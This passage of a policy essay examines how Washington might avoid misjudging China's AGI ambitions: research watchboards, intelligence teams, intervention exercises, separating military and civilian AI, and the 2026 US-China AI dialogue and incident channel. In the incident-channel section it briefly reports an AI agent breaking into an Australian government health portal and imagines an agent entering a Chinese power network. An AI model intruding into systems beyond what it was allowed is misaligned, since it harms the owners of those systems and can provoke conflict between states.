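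Security and safety limit the damage from a wrong estimate of China, but neither improves the estimate.

### Monitoring Chinese research

Before ChatGPT was released, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) proposed a "watchboard" in *China's Advanced AI Research* to track Chinese work on general AI. They built a prototype from public sources, mostly in Chinese, starting with about 30 organisations chosen for their standing, published research and stated goals. The list covers ordinary machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. Analysts would update the database and look for changes that might give early warning of an advance. Hannas and colleagues noted that the United States had no such system for foreign science and technology.

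The breadth of the list helps analysts notice routes to AGI that do not depend on language models, but it also makes the results hard to interpret. Hannas and colleagues rejected the term AGI and tracked "general AI", which for them could be less capable than people, about as capable, or more so. Even many entries on the watchboard would therefore not show whether China was trying to match human intelligence. Hannas and Chang later treated the Chinese term and "AGI" as interchangeable, so an analyst using the database has to know which definition applied when each entry was made.

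A long list of indicators also produces false alarms. Suppose an agency's watchboard has 30 independent indicators, and each has a 5 per cent chance of going off in a year when nothing unusual is happening. At least one will go off in about 79 per cent of those quiet years. If the agency raises the alarm only when four or more go off, it will raise a false alarm in about 6 per cent of quiet years, but it will also miss a real programme that sets off only three. The threshold sets the balance between over-estimates and under-estimates, so officials ought to choose it deliberately and before they see the data.

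Public sources are also easy to manipulate. A Chinese institute that wants money can announce that it is pursuing AGI, and one that wants to avoid American sanctions can call the same work industrial software. Once Beijing knew which signs Washington was watching, it could suppress or fake them. Hannas and colleagues admit that they may have missed something important, either in a provincial laboratory or in full public view.

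#### Chips, thresholds and a dedicated intelligence team

CNAS recommends tracking both the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for frontier systems. This would mainly correct errors about how close China is to AGI. Neither measure is fully reliable, because R1 performed better than expected from its chips and laboratories can keep their best models private. To correct an error about China's ambition, an agency would need to know whether the chips were going to one frontier laboratory or to many small data centres.

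Finding out what China intends to do with AI probably requires a dedicated intelligence effort. Public sources will not reveal a secret programme, and an ordinary China analyst may not know which training run matters. The Alsos mission of 1944 worked partly because scientists travelled with the officers and could tell a serious reactor project from a weak one. A permanent AI team could likewise combine technical staff, Chinese speakers and secret sources. It could also record and score its forecasts, as Albert Wohlstetter did with forecasts of Soviet missiles.

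A team set up to find a Chinese AGI programme may find one even if none exists, since its budget may depend on it. One safeguard would be to apply the same indicators to Japan or France. If a French programme to put AI in schools set off as many of them as China's plans do, the indicators would be measuring ordinary industrial policy. The agency could also ask some of its analysts to make the best case that China is not racing. Such remedies can backfire, as Betts's examples from the 1970s suggest, because analysts trained to doubt every alarm would eventually dismiss a true one. Scoring the forecasts at least lets the agency see whether it has tended to overestimate or underestimate China's ambitions.

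### Rehearsing an intervention

Jacob Stokes of CNAS also wants Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI. His report divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, or both have it. The choices differ greatly by phase. Sabotage might delay a nearly finished project, but a country that already had AGI could presumably repair the damage and retaliate. Stokes warns that the phases may blur together if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight, leaving officials no clear moment to act.

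An exercise could expose that problem before a crisis. Officials would have to say what evidence they would need before sabotaging a Chinese laboratory, and might discover that no agency could supply it. They might also learn that few of the attacks they had in mind were likely to work. A government that first considers these questions during a crisis is more likely to act on a bad report.

The objection is that such planning is itself provocative. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet officials feared it was cover for a real attack, and Soviet forces in Eastern Europe put some aircraft on alert. Historians disagree about how close this came to war, but NATO had not meant to frighten anyone. A Chinese analyst who read Stokes's recommendation could reasonably conclude that influential Americans were preparing to stop China's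 AI development by force, and Beijing might then hide its laboratories more carefully.

This is a stronger objection to publicity than to planning. Chinese officials presumably assume that the Pentagon plans for most things, so they would learn little from a closed-door discussion among American officials. Practising the sabotage on real networks, however, might alarm them greatly. The exercise would also be less dangerous if it included a case in which the Chinese project was harmless, because participants would have to consider what an unnecessary attack would start. Such a rehearsal could make officials slower to act on a mistaken belief about China, though it cannot correct the belief.

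### Making military and civilian AI distinguishable

In *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article in the journal *International Organization*, the American political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask why states manage to limit some technologies and not others. They compare how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look very closely to catch a violation when the uses look alike, but close inspection also gives away military and commercial secrets if the technology is widely used in both. A state that faces both problems will often prefer no agreement.

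AI is about as bad as a technology can be on both points. An inspector who saw enough of a data centre to be sure it was not training a weapons system would probably also learn how its owner built its best commercial model. Vaynman and Volpe propose changing the technology so that military and civilian uses look different, instead of only sending more inspectors. For example, a country could keep its military training runs in separate, declared buildings, or equip civilian data centres with chips that could not run certain military software. An inspector could then check the boundary without examining everything inside it. In Jervis's terms, this would move AI out of the category where offence and defence look alike.

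Both countries are currently bringing civilian and military AI closer together. China's 2017 plan told civilian and military researchers to share their work, and in 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An army can also convert a general-purpose civilian model to military use in an afternoon by copying it and giving it new instructions.

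The proposal to separate civilian and military AI would also do more to ease fear of attack than fear of AGI. Separation could correct the belief that a particular hospital computing cluster was a military project, but it could not show whether China was trying to reach AGI first. If a wholly civilian laboratory built a system that could design weapons, run an economy and improve itself, its civilian status would not reassure anyone who expected AGI to bring a decisive advantage.

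### The talks of 2026

The two governments had tried to discuss AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie concluded that Washington should again refuse any deal that traded chips for safety promises. But it noted that Chinese investment in AI safety had grown since the Geneva talks.

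| Date in 2026 | Outcome on AI | What it could do about a misjudgement |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May, Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to start a government dialogue | Nothing until it meets |
| September, trade talks in the US | First round of the dialogue | Begin to correct one |
| 23–25 September, Washington | A channel for AI incidents; a further round due by November | Manage the effects |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Humans to be involved in military decisions that use AI; "joint guardrails" | Manage the effects, if either government adds details |

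The two governments have held at least one round of the AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the first round took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, shortly before Xi's state visit. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a second round for 27 November. In early December there seemed to be no public account of that meeting, so it may have taken place quietly or been postponed.

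The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and says that both leaders agreed to use the term, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" instead.

#### The incident channel

Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, in discussions before the summit, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House did not define an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. An agent built on OpenAI's models had already broken into an Australian government health data portal. Triolo adds in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government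 would first have to make its own companies report such events, and that both would then need a common threshold and technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan expects the channel to cover accidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Chinese negotiators seem to have had similar questions. People involved told Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the November round might settle what counts as a major risk, which events each side must report and how quickly (commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

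The channel would be most useful if an American AI agent accidentally entered a Chinese power company's network. Without a message from Washington, Beijing might take the intrusion for the sabotage that some American strategists recommend. But a government that had ordered an attack would also have good reason to call it an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either side could convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Sharing technical records of the agent's behaviour might help, though it would also reveal how the agent worked. Even if Beijing believed the explanation, it would learn about only one incident, not whether America was trying to dominate China.

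#### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. At the White House, Xi then called for AI to stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump sounded more worried by November, when he returned from Shenzhen and told reporters that the technology "may be too super". He said he and Xi would set up joint guardrails, but not what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already said that dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

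AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions the same day. The understanding appears broader than a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the other could check its compliance, or how much a human would have to do. If both governments kept to the new understanding, it would reduce the danger of the "flash war" that Brundage fears, even if they had badly misjudged each other.

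#### What could correct a misjudgement

The most promising item may be a modest one, an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to make this exchange, and that the dialogue was meant partly to prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A government's tests give some indication of what it expects. If Chinese officials brought detailed tests for models that improve themselves or escape control, Americans would learn that Beijing took such systems seriously. If they brought tests for faked videos and factory robots, that would fit the view that diffusion comes first. Either side could prepare a misleading list, but technical staff who met regularly would find it hard to keep pretending about work they did not understand.

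This would be weak evidence and could mislead. A government might develop careful tests for superintelligence because it was building one, or because it feared somebody else was. The models of disclosure suggest that talks revealing only how capable each side's AI systems were could make a close race more dangerous. The dialogue would better correct a mistake about ambition if the two sides also discussed where their largest clusters were going and why. CNAS recommends putting AGI on the agenda, but neither government has said publicly that it is there.

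Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the next subject be what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could check some of that by testing the models the other's companies release, without needing to know what those companies hoped to build next. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
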